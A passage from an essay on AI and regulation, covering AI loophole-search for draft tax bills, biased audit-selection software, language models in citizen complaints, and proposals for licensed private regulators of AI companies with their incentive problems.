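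Governments could also check a law for gaps before they pass it. The legal scholar Andrew Blair-Stanek and two computer scientists proposed in *Shelter Check* (2022) that legislators run a draft tax bill through an AI system that searches for ways to avoid the tax. Companies' advisers will run the same search anyway once the bill becomes law. The system would not find every scheme, and legislators can leave a gap on purpose. But they could no longer claim not to know about a loophole that the system had flagged.

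Cheaper enforcement, however, tends to concentrate on the cases that are cheapest to pursue. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues (2023) found that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not record race. Much of the gap came from the way its software selected people who claimed a tax credit for low earners, whose returns are simple and can be audited by post. The researchers found that a system built to recover the largest sums of unpaid tax would have selected different taxpayers. The authority's software did what it was designed to do, as did the simulated regulator whose objective would have favoured a cartel.

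Citizens also benefit from AI. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped to write about 18% of the text in complaints to the American consumer finance regulator, with slightly more use in areas where fewer people had degrees. This probably makes the rules more accessible to people who have never written a formal letter. In Britain, a service called Objector offers, for £45, to find grounds for opposing a neighbour's planning application and write the objection. Planning officers may well see an unmanageable number of objections, while residents see a chance to be heard that they could not previously afford. Officials who want to keep that access without being overwhelmed will have to verify who is writing, which is more useful than trying to detect AI prose.

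### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests a way round the shortage of expertise in government. The legislature would set the outcomes it wants and require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. These regulators would choose their own methods, compete for clients and invest in better tools, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. Both the regulators and the AI companies would then have a profit motive to meet the legislature's goals, which makes this an unusually pure version of the rule-making channel.

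Suppose one private regulator charges €2 million a year and another charges €1 million. Companies will choose the cheaper one whether it has found a better method, which benefits everybody, or just checks companies less thoroughly. Only the government can tell which is true, and only if it can measure the outcome itself.

A licensing office can often judge regulators by their results when the harms are ordinary, since accidents involving self-driving cars, for example, are frequent enough to count. Catastrophes are too rare for this. If five companies run for five years without a disaster, that record of 25 company-years is still compatible with an annual risk of around 11% for each company. The office would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, and the scheme was created because the government lacked much the same experts needed to do that.

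Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) modelled the proposal in *Both Eyes Open* and found it easy to get the payments wrong. If the government rewards private regulators only for catching unsafe conduct, companies learn to behave just as well as the scrutiny they face requires, and the regulators lose the reason to improve. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money from any that miss something they should have found. This depends on the government being able to discover what the regulators missed.

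An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who pays an auditor. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) then worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and re-measure some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment relied on physical measurements that a second team could repeat with the same instrument, and nobody has an equivalent instrument for an AI model's intentions.

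The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI already resemble Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, except that they have no licence. The companies selected them, agreed the terms with them and can decline to renew their contracts. A law could change this at fairly low cost by having a public body assign the assessors, pay them from a levy on developers and receive their unredacted reports in confidence, as bank supervisors do. The audits in the FRONTIER Act could be a start if Congress decides who chooses the auditor.
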